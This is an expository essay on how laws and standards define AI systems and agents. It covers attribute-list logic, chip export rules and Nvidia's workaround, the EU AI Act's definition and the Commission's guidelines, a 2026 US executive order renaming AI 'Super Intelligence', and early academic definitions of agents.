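# How law defines AI agents, autonomous systems and frontier models, and where the definitions fail

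## What an attribute-list definition is and how it fails

An attribute-list definition covers anything that has the listed attributes, which may mean all of them, any of them or enough of them. Legislators, standards bodies and AI companies usually write this kind of definition when they make rules for particular kinds of artificial intelligence, such as AI agents, self-driving vehicles and the most capable general-purpose models. A rule might cover a system that operates without human involvement, makes plans, uses software tools or was trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The European Union's definition of an AI system, for example, depends on autonomy and inference.

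The definition sets the rule's scope. A duty to test, register or report has no effect until people know whether it applies to them, and someone building a system needs to know that long before a court considers the question. Agreement on scope has been hard to reach. Casey and Lemley (2020) concluded in *You Might Be a Robot* that nobody, including experts, had offered a decent definition of robots or AI, and that legal definitions had already covered things they were not meant to cover. In 2017, New York City's council set up a task force on the city's use of "automated decision systems". As O'Shaughnessy (2022) recounts in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, a city agency objected that the proposed definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. After eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal from examining how the city used such systems to saying which systems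 should be subject to oversight.

### Clear centers and unclear edges

A drafter could use an ordinary word instead of a list, but some cases would still be unclear. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an airplane. Hart argued that a general word must have standard instances that nobody doubts, since otherwise people could not communicate. Around this core of settled meaning, he wrote, lies a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard case and lack others. A toy car, for example, has wheels and the right shape but carries nobody, while an airplane carries people and has an engine but does not travel by road. The facts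 do not settle such cases, so whoever applies the rule has to decide them.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the airplane example from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case about whether an airplane counted as a vehicle under a federal law against moving stolen vehicles across state lines. Hart also remarked that human invention keeps producing new variants on familiar things, and anyone regulating software faces the same problem.

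A drafter uses an attribute list to shrink a word's penumbra, the range of cases where it is unclear whether the word applies. The list breaks the word into features that people can check one at a time. How well this works depends on the features. People usually agree on whether a thing has wheels, but "autonomous" has a penumbra of its own, perhaps a wider one than "vehicle".

### The logic of a list

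Suppose the park's managers replace "vehicle" with three attributes: the thing has wheels, it has a motor, and it carries a person.

If the managers join the three attributes with "and", they have written a conjunctive list, which requires every attribute. Cars and motor scooters meet it, but bicycles and roller skates do not because they have no motor. If the managers use "or", they have written a disjunctive list, which requires only one attribute. This list also covers bicycles, roller skates, baby carriages and horses.

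Let W, M and P be the sets of things with wheels, with motors and with a person aboard. The conjunctive list covers the intersection W ∩ M ∩ P, and the disjunctive list covers the union W ∪ M ∪ P. Adding a required attribute to the conjunctive list, such as a weight above 200 kilograms, intersects the set it covers with another, so that set shrinks or stays the same. Adding an alternative to the disjunctive list enlarges the set it covers or leaves it unchanged. An exclusion, a clause that removes named things such as ambulances, subtracts a set from what either list covers.

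In general, an attribute-list definition can list n attributes and cover anything that has at least k of them. The list is conjunctive when k equals n and disjunctive when k is 1. If the park rule requires any two of its three attributes, it again covers bicycles (which have wheels and a rider) and motorized toy cars. Raising k narrows the definition, while adding an attribute without changing k widens it.

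Real lists mix these forms. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on any of four measures of processing performance. The score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The four measures were for conventional digital processors, other digital computing units, analog units and combinations of these. The definition thus joined one required attribute to a disjunctive list, T ∩ (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ P₃ ∪ P₄), so a chip with a slower data rate fell outside it however high its score.

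### Over- and under-inclusion, and who pays

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things its makers did not mean to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses things they did mean to cover. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett says legal definitions should avoid both faults. Whether a definition has either fault depends on the rule's purpose, and it can have both at once. For example, the park's conjunctive list lets in a driverless delivery cart but keeps out an occupied motorized wheelchair.

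Over-inclusion burdens those who make, sell or use the things wrongly covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the chip rule, summarizes comments from companies and their representatives describing this burden. One commenter estimated that tens of millions of components, software items and technologies would each need analysis or marking. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace basic American goods. Another commenter expected smaller firms without specialist knowledge to "over-comply" by giving up legitimate trade that the rule did not restrict. Over-compliance makes a definition that people cannot follow over-inclusive in practice, even where its wording is not. The agency rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could understand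 the rule, but it simplified the calculations.

Under-inclusion harms the people the rule was meant to protect. In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, UK regulators used an algorithm to work out students' grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. Its statistical methods were decades old, so a definition of AI limited to modern machine learning would not have covered it. As O'Shaughnessy points out, it still raised the problems of bias that people associate with complex systems. After a public outcry, senior civil servants resigned.

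Companies whose products a definition wrongly covers can complain more easily than people harmed by systems it wrongly leaves out. An exporter knows when a rule covers its product and can hire a lawyer to object, but a job applicant whom an unregulated formula has ranked last may never learn that the formula exists. O'Shaughnessy recommends that regulators start with a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or where the harm is specific to complex systems. This is sound advice for a light duty such as disclosure, but it is harder to accept for an export license, where every item wrongly covered may mean a lost sale.

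### Two tests

One way to expose a faulty list is to look for a system that fits the wording but is plainly outside the rule's purpose. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller put a counterexample of this kind to Hart. He asked whether the ban on vehicles in the park would keep out a working military truck that some patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal there as a war memorial. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what the rule is for.

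Schauer thinks Fuller found the right problem but explained it badly. The truck works as an example only because it is a vehicle. A memorial bed of poppies would not have conflicted with the rule. The rule's words must therefore have a meaning separate from its purpose, or the two could never conflict. Schauer concedes that the truck is an imperfect example, since someone might say that a thing that cannot move is no longer a vehicle, and he prefers another of Fuller's examples. A railway station forbids sleeping, to keep homeless people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. Sleep is a physiological state, so the passenger is asleep whatever the rule's purpose.

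Critics of legal definitions often conflate two problems. One is Hart's penumbra, where it is unclear whether a definition's words apply to a case. The other is the counterexample, where the words clearly apply but shouldn't. More precise wording helps only with the first.

The other test is avoidance by design, which means building, splitting or describing a system so that it lacks a listed attribute while doing the same work. How easy this is depends heavily on the form of the list. Take again a definition that covers anything with at least k of n attributes, and a covered system that has m of them. The system escapes when it has only k − 1 left, so its designer has to remove m − k + 1 attributes and will naturally choose those that are least burdensome to remove, counting both the redesign and the lost usefulness. Under a conjunctive list, k and m both equal n, so the designer has to remove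 only the least burdensome attribute. Under a disjunctive list, k is 1, so the designer has to remove all m attributes, and the total burden is the sum of the burdens of removing each one (assuming that removing one does not make it easier to remove another).

An extra required attribute can therefore weaken a conjunctive list in two ways. Drafters tend to add one as a concession to people who find a rule too broad. The addition narrows the coverage, as they intended, but it may also give those still covered an easier way to avoid the rule. Disjunctive lists are much harder to avoid, but they have more counterexamples because each alternative adds its own.

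Nvidia's response to the October 2022 chip rule shows the mechanism. In August 2022, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had disclosed that an initial government ban put $400 million in expected quarterly sales from China at risk, according to Fortune (2023). To fall below the October rule's performance measures, Nvidia would have had to sell slower processors. It was much easier to reduce the transfer rate. Nvidia's A100 chip moved data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and the A800, its replacement for Chinese customers, moved it at 400, The Express Tribune reported. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, echoing the rule, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the transfer rate. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) noted that Nvidia and other companies had reduced the bandwidth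 without changing peak processing performance.

The A800's slower connections made it somewhat worse for building large clusters, but it could still do much of the same work. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule in October 2023, it gave as its reason that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily.

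The revision used three of the moves described above. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the agency deleted the transfer rate, so that processing performance alone was enough to bring a chip under control. It also added performance density as an alternative criterion, to address a workaround that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes, in which a buyer uses a larger number of small chips that together match one restricted chip. Finally, the agency exempted chips for consumer applications.

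A designer can try to avoid the rule by qualifying for one of its exclusions. The agency seems to have anticipated this. In the 2023 rule, it asked the public how to define more specifically the chips "not designed or marketed" for data centers, since a company could try to meet that wording by changing how it describes a chip. It also required exporters to give notice before shipping certain chips with performance just under the limit, and gave the government 25 days to decide whether a license was necessary.

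A numerical limit leaves almost no borderline cases, which Hart called the penumbra, so it gives small exporters the certainty they need. But the same clarity helps anyone who wants to stop just short of the limit, as Nvidia did.

### What counts as an agent, and five test systems

Drafters can borrow a definition of AI agents from computer science. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, defines an agent as anything one can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through actuators". A sensor is whatever brings information in, and an actuator is whatever the agent acts with, so for a software agent, reading a file counts as perceiving and writing one counts as acting.

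A thermostat meets this definition, since its thermometer is a sensor and the switch that turns on the heating is an actuator. Russell, Norvig and Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of teaching slides based on the book, includes thermostats among its examples. The textbook chapter adds that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", though it says this would be of little use. The chapter offers the notion of an agent as a tool for analyzing systems, and expressly not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A legislator who copied the definition into a statute would be using it to make that division. The definition is a conjunctive list, the narrow form, but almost any working device has both attributes and therefore meets it.

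Five systems are useful test cases for any stricter definition. The first and simplest is the thermostat. The second is a spreadsheet formula that ranks job applicants by adding up weighted scores. The third is a chess program that searches through possible moves and replies by fixed rules that its programmers wrote. The fourth is a coding agent, which is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that can use a computer's command line to run programs and change files in pursuit of a goal someone has set. The fifth is the same coding agent, except that a person must approve each step before it takes effect.

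| System | Acts without a person's approval | Works out several steps ahead | Learned from data | Changes things outside itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Spreadsheet formula | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent with approval | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries depend on how a term is defined. In one common sense, autonomy means acting without a person's approval, and a thermostat is fully autonomous. Russell and Norvig instead say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives for itself, and by that definition an ordinary thermostat has almost none.

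Whether a system is a counterexample also depends on the rule's purpose. The spreadsheet formula looks like a counterexample if the rule is meant to stop software from getting out of control. But if the rule is meant to prevent discrimination in hiring, the definition should cover the formula, however simple its arithmetic.

Suppose the purpose is to govern software that can do damage on a computer by carrying out long tasks. A disjunctive list of the four attributes covers all five systems, including the thermostat. A conjunctive list covers only the unsupervised coding agent, and its developer can avoid coverage by adding an approval prompt, even if the user approves everything without reading it. A rule that requires any three of the four attributes covers only the two coding agents in the table. To avoid this rule, the developer of the unsupervised agent would have to remove two attributes,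 and the approval prompt removes only one.

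## General definitions of an AI system: any degree of autonomy, plus inference

Most general legal definitions of AI descend from one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote. The OECD is an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. In 2019 its members adopted a recommendation that defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans define. A second sentence added that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy.

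The US Congress copied the first sentence almost word for word in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 but left out the sentence on autonomy. The definition is codified at 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3).

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. It replaced human-defined objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones, since training data can give a system goals that nobody wrote down. It added "content" to the outputs, which extended the definition to programs that write text or make pictures. It also required that the system infer, from the input it receives, how to generate its outputs.

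In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to cover software built with any technique on a list, which included machine learning, logic-based methods and "statistical approaches". The EU's legislators dropped the list, and Article 3(1) of the AI Act, the general AI law they passed in 2024, closely follows the OECD's revised wording. Later that year, California's Assembly Bill 2885 put a single, similar definition of AI into several of the state's codes.

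| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy | Adaptiveness after deployment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Varying levels | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US federal law, in force 2021 | Human-defined | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | In a second sentence |
| OECD, revised 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Varies | Varies | Required |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Varying levels | Optional | Required |
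| California, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Varies | Not mentioned | Required |

None of these definitions sets a minimum level of autonomy. The American definition is also unclear about inference. It follows the OECD's sentence with one that describes AI systems as perceiving environments, turning those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and using "model inference" to formulate options.

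The second sentence can be read as a requirement or as only a description of typical AI. If it is only a description, the first sentence is the whole test, and a thermostat passes because someone sets an objective of 20 degrees and the device decides when to heat a real room. If it is a requirement, the thermostat fails because it builds no model from what it senses. The spreadsheet formula that ranks job applicants and the rule-based chess program also fail, because people wrote their models by hand.

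Another federal definition, in the defense authorization act for 2019, is a list, and a system qualifies by meeting any one entry. The first entry, which appears in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, covers an artificial system that either learns from experience or does its work with little human supervision in "varying and unpredictable circumstances". This is closer to a real autonomy requirement, but a thermostat could still meet it, because it works unsupervised in unpredictable weather.

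### The seven elements of the EU definition

The main guide to Article 3(1) is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), adopted that July as document C(2025) 5053. The guidelines do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But companies have good reason to read them. A tool that is not an AI system escapes much of the Act, as Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) points out, while breaking one of the Act's prohibitions can cost up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. (General-purpose AI models have separate rules.)

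The Commission divides the definition into seven elements.

| Element | The Commission's reading | What the element excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any hardware and software that computes, including quantum and biological computers | A clerk with a paper checklist |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Some independence from human involvement | Fully manual tools |
| May exhibit adaptiveness | Self-learning during use, which is optional | Nothing |
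| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals that developers encode, or that people can deduce from behavior | Nothing |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Learning from data, or reasoning from encoded knowledge | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
| Outputs such as predictions or decisions | Four broad categories, including content and recommendations | Almost nothing |
| Can influence environments | Physical objects, digital spaces and data flows | Almost nothing |

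Most of the seven attributes in the definition do not narrow it. Adaptiveness is optional, so systems qualify with or without it. Almost any useful program has an objective, at least an implicit one, and produces an output that can influence something. Conventus Law's *Guidance On "AI systems". Does An Elephantine Definition Matter?*, a commentary from the law firm Linklaters, says it is unclear what influencing an environment could mean beyond providing an output. It also complains that the words "varying" and "may" compound the vagueness.

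On the Commission's reading, a system does not need all seven elements throughout its life. An element can be enough even if it appears only in the building phase or only in the use phase. A spam filter that learned from examples and then stopped learning is still an AI system, because the inference took place while its developers were building it.

### How little autonomy is enough

Recital 12 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this as excluding only systems designed to operate "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention". Under paragraph 18, a system has enough autonomy if it produces an output that nobody "explicitly and exactly specified", even if a person supplies all the input by hand.

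A pocket calculator seems to pass this test, because neither the user who types in a sum nor the manufacturer has specified the answer to that particular sum. Paragraph 18 uses an expert system (a program that applies knowledge written down by specialists) as an example of sufficient independence, even though its rules fix its answer to any given input. So a calculator can seemingly pass even though the rules of arithmetic fix its answers. Conventus Law makes the same complaint using the example of a word processor, which runs without continuing intervention from the company that made it. Software in which every output follows a movement of the user's hand, such as a simple drawing program, does not pass.

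In paragraph 20 of its guidelines, the Commission adds that a system needs a "reasonable degree" of independence. The word "reasonable" is not in the phrase from recital 12, and the guidelines include no way to measure it.

The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines autonomy far more strictly. A system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that works without human intervention under specified conditions but cannot make those changes is automated. By that definition, a driverless taxi that takes passengers where they ask to go is highly automated but not autonomous, because it cannot change its own goal to delivering parcels. A coding agent pursuing a user's goal would not be autonomous either, unless it could replace that goal. The Commission quotes the standard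 in its guidelines to support its account of inference, but does not use the standard's definition of autonomy.

Requiring ISO's kind of autonomy would have been a mistake. Because a system must meet every required element of the EU's definition, almost no commercial product would count as an AI system, and a developer could avoid the Act by preventing its product from changing its goal. The Act's low threshold also stops a developer from taking a coding agent outside Article 3(1) by adding an approval prompt, since the agent still generates proposals that nobody specified. For the same reason, a hiring tool whose recommendations a manager evaluates remains within the definition.

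A calculator can meet the autonomy requirement, so that requirement does not distinguish AI from other software. The Commission nearly concedes this in paragraph 15, where it describes inference as the key to a system's autonomy. The definition must therefore rely on inference to separate AI from ordinary programs.

### Inference carries the distinction

"Infer" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, which ISO/IEC 22989 uses, inference is reasoning from known premises to conclusions, where a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model or raw data. Any program that computes a result from data does this or something very close to it. The narrow sense concerns how a system gets its method of computing. According to recital 12, AI systems can also "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data".

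The European Commission relies on both senses but gives more weight to the second. Article 3(1) requires a system to infer *how* to generate outputs, which the Commission takes to refer to the building phase. For example, a programmer might write a spam filter that blocks any message containing three words from a list of forty suspicious ones. The developers of another filter might give a learning program thousands of e-mails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and the program works out which features indicate spam. Both filters may block the same message, but only the second is an AI system, because it derived its own method.

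This distinction works well for machine learning but is hard to apply to the other family of techniques in recital 12, "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". These systems don't learn from data. Specialists encode facts and rules, and the program draws conclusions from them. But recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and an expert system's rules also come from natural persons.

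The guidelines do not resolve this conflict. In paragraph 39 the Commission names early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but in paragraph 55 it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ. Paragraph 39 also lists sorting and searching among the operations knowledge-based AI uses to reason, whereas paragraph 46 excludes database software that sorts and filters from the definition. Conventus Law remarks that all computer programs use logic. Perhaps the best way to reconcile these passages is to ask whether a program combines its rules into chains of reasoning that its programmers did not lay out in advance, but the Commission does not offer that test, and the answer would be a matter of degree.

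### Four kinds of excluded system

The Commission tries to mark the definition's boundary by describing four groups of systems that fall outside it. Its reasons for exclusion differ by group, and some of those reasons conflict with the definition.

Basic data processing is the easiest exclusion to defend because the reason for it comes from the definition. These systems involve no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of their life cycle. They include database software that finds everyone who bought a product last month, standard spreadsheet software without AI features, a program that calculates an average from a survey, and a dashboard that charts sales by region.

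The spreadsheet formula for ranking job applicants belongs here if a manager chose the weights. Suppose the manager instead runs the spreadsheet's built-in regression function on records of past hires and copies the resulting weights into the formula. The formula does the same arithmetic, but its weights now come from data. Because the Commission counts the building phase, it should treat the two versions differently, although an inspector who saw only the finished spreadsheet could not tell them apart.

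Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding good answers when exact ones would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax. Such a program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions with a formula its programmers wrote, then picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent plays well.

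The Commission gives two reasons in paragraph 48 for excluding the chess program. The program needs no prior learning from data, and heuristic methods may lack adaptability compared with systems that learn from experience. Neither is a good reason under Article 3(1). Knowledge-based systems do not learn from data either, yet the Commission includes them, and paragraph 23 says that adaptiveness is not a decisive condition. Paragraph 39 also lists "search and optimisation methods" among knowledge-based AI techniques, and minimax is a standard search method. The better argument for excluding the chess program is that people defined all its rules, but this would also exclude many expert systems.

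The European Commission excludes simple prediction systems from the definition of an AI system "due to its performance", meaning that a basic statistical rule can do as well. It accepts that such systems may technically rely on machine learning. Examples include a program that always forecasts a stock's historical average price, one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and a tool that estimates how long a customer complaint will take to resolve.

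Excluding the examples in paragraph 49 is harmless, but performance is a strange reason for doing so. Taken literally, the paragraph excludes every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". If a company trained a large neural network to predict which tenants will fall behind on rent, and it turned out no more accurate than a simple rule, the network would not be an AI system until the company improved it. Yet a poor predictor can do more harm than a good one to the people it is used on, and a vendor hoping to avoid the Act would have a motive to publish modest test results. The paragraph makes sense only if it applies just to trivial predictors such as averages, as in all its examples.

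Optimization aids are the most disputed group. Operators of communications satellites can use machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth. Weather forecasters can replace slow calculations about clouds or turbulence with a learned model and feed its estimates into an established physical simulation. The Commission acknowledges that these systems have "the capacity to infer", but excludes them from the definition because they speed up familiar calculations and, in its view, do not go beyond basic data processing.

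In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) identifies a contradiction here. Under recital 12, a capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL argues that any one of the three is enough. A system that infers in the Act's sense therefore cannot be doing only basic data processing. Conventus Law adds that the exclusion of weather models seems to depend on a subjective view of their purpose rather than an objective view of the technology, and that many AI tools themselves solve optimization problems.

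The Commission suggests that use "in consolidated manner for many years" is one sign that a method is basic data processing. ICCL calls this bizarre and considers the length of use irrelevant. The guidelines' own examples of AI support ICCL, since they include medical expert systems, which were first built in the 1970s, and spam filters that learn from labelled e-mail, which have been common for more than two decades. A test based on age would also exclude more systems from the definition each year without any change in the law.

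Long use of a method is some evidence that engineers understand it and know how it fails. That may justify trusting a weather model, but it is less reassuring when people use the method to judge other people. The mathematics behind the algorithm that graded British students in 2020 was familiar, but that did not protect the students.

### Logistic regression and a claim for benefits

Logistic regression, which statisticians have used since the middle of the twentieth century, estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of facts. Suppose a welfare office wants to automate decisions on a housing benefit. It has records of 20,000 claims that officials approved or refused, with each claimant's monthly income in hundreds of euros, x₁, and number of children, x₂. The model is

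p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂,

and p is the estimated probability that an official would have approved the claim. Nobody chooses the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂. The software searches for the values that make the 20,000 recorded decisions, taken together, as probable as possible.

Suppose it arrives at b₀ = 2, b₁ = −0.25 and b₂ = 0.5. A claimant with two children and 1,200 euros a month has z = 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, so p = 0.5. A claimant with two children and 1,600 euros has z = 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, so p is about 0.27. If the office pays everyone who scores at least 0.5, the first claimant gets the benefit and the second does not. If officials in the past were wrong to refuse families like the second, decisions based on these weights will repeat their mistake.

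The system has every element that Article 3(1) requires. It runs on a machine and decides each claim without anyone specifying the result. Its objective is explicit because the software maximizes a probability, which the Commission gives as an example of an encoded objective. The software derived its weights from labelled examples, which fits the guidelines' description of supervised learning. Its output is a decision that affects someone's income. The Act also lists this use as high-risk, under evaluating people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits.

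Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines puts all this in doubt by excluding systems that improve mathematical optimization, or that accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Several readers took this to exclude regression itself. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. Summaries by two law firms, Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, also give regression methods as examples of excluded systems.

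ICCL disagrees. It argues that paragraph 42 mentions regression only in the context of improving optimization, and that the method remains covered in other uses. It cites paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that improve computational performance with adjustments to a system's "decision making models". On ICCL's reading, speeding up a satellite network's calculations only improves performance, while fitting a model to decide who gets benefits adjusts a decision-making model, so the welfare office's system is within the Act.

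The best reply to ICCL begins with the rest of paragraph 42, where the Commission says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and treats many years of use as a sign of this. Learned models of satellite traffic are fairly new, so "those models" most naturally means the regression methods themselves. A two-variable regression also comes close to the "basic statistical learning rule" of paragraph 49, and the legislators removed "statistical approaches" from the Commission's 2021 proposal.

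A policy argument supports the same conclusion. A judge can read the two weights in the example and ask whether housing benefit law permits them, which is impossible with the millions of weights in a neural network. A legislator might reasonably reserve the Act's demanding duties for systems that nobody can read, and leave a short formula to ordinary administrative law.

This reply may well describe what the Commission meant, but it is weaker as an interpretation of the Act, which the Commission cannot narrow through guidelines. The legislators removed the whole list of techniques, including machine learning, so the removal is no evidence that they wanted to exclude statistics in particular. A readable formula also protects claimants only if someone reads it, and the duties on high-risk systems exist partly to make providers document and test what they sell. ICCL has the stronger legal argument,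 though its reading of paragraph 42 is generous.

The Act's structure strengthens ICCL's case, because the definition of an AI system is only a first filter, and a second one picks out particular uses. The European Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Including a weather model in the definition would therefore usually place little burden on its makers, whereas excluding logistic regression would exempt from the Act every system that uses it, including those that decide who can afford rent.

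Conventus Law suggests that the unclear boundary may not matter much in practice, because the sophisticated technology needed for highly regulated uses will often clearly be AI. The welfare office is a counterexample, since its use is highly regulated but its technology is simple. A Canadian government definition that appears in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* covers such simple technology by including both regression and rules-based systems among its techniques.

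The uncertainty also gives vendors an easy way to try to design products that fall outside the definition. A company could replace a neural network with a logistic regression, perhaps losing a little accuracy, and cite paragraph 42. Or it could fit the regression in-house, round the weights to whole numbers, and sell the office a table of points, such as plus two for each child and minus one for each hundred euros of income. The table would look like rules written by people. It should still count as AI, because the exclusion for basic data processing requires that no learning took place at any stage, but a regulator would need the vendor's development records to discover that learning had taken place.

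The Commission could have cleared this up before it adopted the guidelines in July 2025. ICCL published its criticism in February, when the guidelines first appeared, but the adopted version still contains the exact sentences ICCL quoted. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) describes the guidelines as open to updating in light of practical experience.

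The EU amended the AI Act in a regulation published on July 24, 2026. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, reports that the main changes concern deadlines, the powers of supervisory authorities and how the rules are put into effect. Article 3(1) had applied since February 2025, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, reports that they rolled back nothing already in force. The amendments postponed the obligations for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, so the welfare office has longer to find out whether those obligations apply to it.

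### The same definition under the name "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on their websites and in correspondence, reports and other non-statutory documents.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies and systems that the term "artificial intelligence" already covers in section 9401(3). The definition does not require the hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities that technology companies usually mean by "superintelligence". If the first sentence of section 9401(3) is the whole test, a thermostat qualifies as Super Intelligence. President Biden's October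 2023 executive order on AI used the same section for its definition, so the two orders cover the same systems under different names.

Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, explains that the order leaves the scope of federal law unchanged unless Congress amends the statutes. Existing regulations and contracts also keep their wording. Companies that sell software to the government therefore have to handle two vocabularies for the same products, a problem that Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects to reach contracts, internal policies and supplier questionnaires. Federal agencies still use both terms. Giella found both on one State Department page, and found "AI" in half of the twelve science projects that the Energy Department had announced as advancing Super Intelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered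 state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" regardless of the federal term.

None of this changes anyone's legal duties, because courts apply the definition attached to a term rather than its ordinary associations, but a new definition would. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress from California, has said that Congress will use "SI" only for frontier language models that have reached or come close to superintelligence. A statute that followed Lieu's usage would cover at most a few models, while in the president's order the term covers even an e-mail spam filter.

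## Agentic AI defined by abilities: planning, tools and action

The EU's definition of an AI system covers both a spam filter and a coding agent. Legislators who worry about software that deletes files, spends money or sends messages need a narrower term, and the usual candidate is "agentic AI". The term generally refers to one or more AI agents that pursue multistep goals with little supervision. Drafters mostly define it by abilities, such as making plans, using tools and acting on things outside the system.

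### Two lists from the 1990s

Computer scientists argued about such definitions three decades ago. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings surveyed the field in *Intelligent Agents*, an article that shares its main title with Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter. They listed four properties of an agent in what they called the weak sense:

- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions;
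- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time;
- pro-activeness: it pursues goals on its own initiative as well as reacting.

This definition requires an agent to have all four properties of autonomy, reactivity, social ability and initiative. It excludes a thermostat, which is autonomous and reactive but does not communicate with others or take the initiative. A coding agent meets the definition if talking with its user counts as social ability.

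Many AI researchers used "agent" in a stronger sense, to mean a system that people describe or build in mental terms such as belief and intention. Wooldridge and Jennings concede that such descriptions fit almost anything. They quote a remark that one can coherently treat a light switch as a cooperative agent, which transmits current when it believes that we want it to. That description is useless only because we already understand the switch. They therefore suggest that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description uses mental terms. In a statute, this definition would make coverage depend on how well people understood the software, so a system could stop being an agent once an engineer had explained it.

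In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected ten definitions and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. Under their own definition, an autonomous agent must meet every one of several conditions. It must be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, and pursue its own agenda. More unusually, its actions must affect what it senses later. A payroll program is not an agent under this definition. Its input could be called sensing and its output acting, but the output does not normally change what the program senses next. The program also runs once and then stops until someone calls it again.

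The feedback requirement helps lawyers because an inspector can check it by watching the system work. A coding agent meets it when it changes a file, runs the tests and reads an error message caused by that change. The spreadsheet formula that ranks job applicants fails it for the same reasons as the payroll program. But a thermostat also meets it, because the heat it switches on raises the temperature it measures next. Franklin and Graesser accepted that thermostats counted as agents. They thought their class of agents was too large to be useful, and proposed narrowing it for each purpose by adding properties such as learning or the ability to move between machines.

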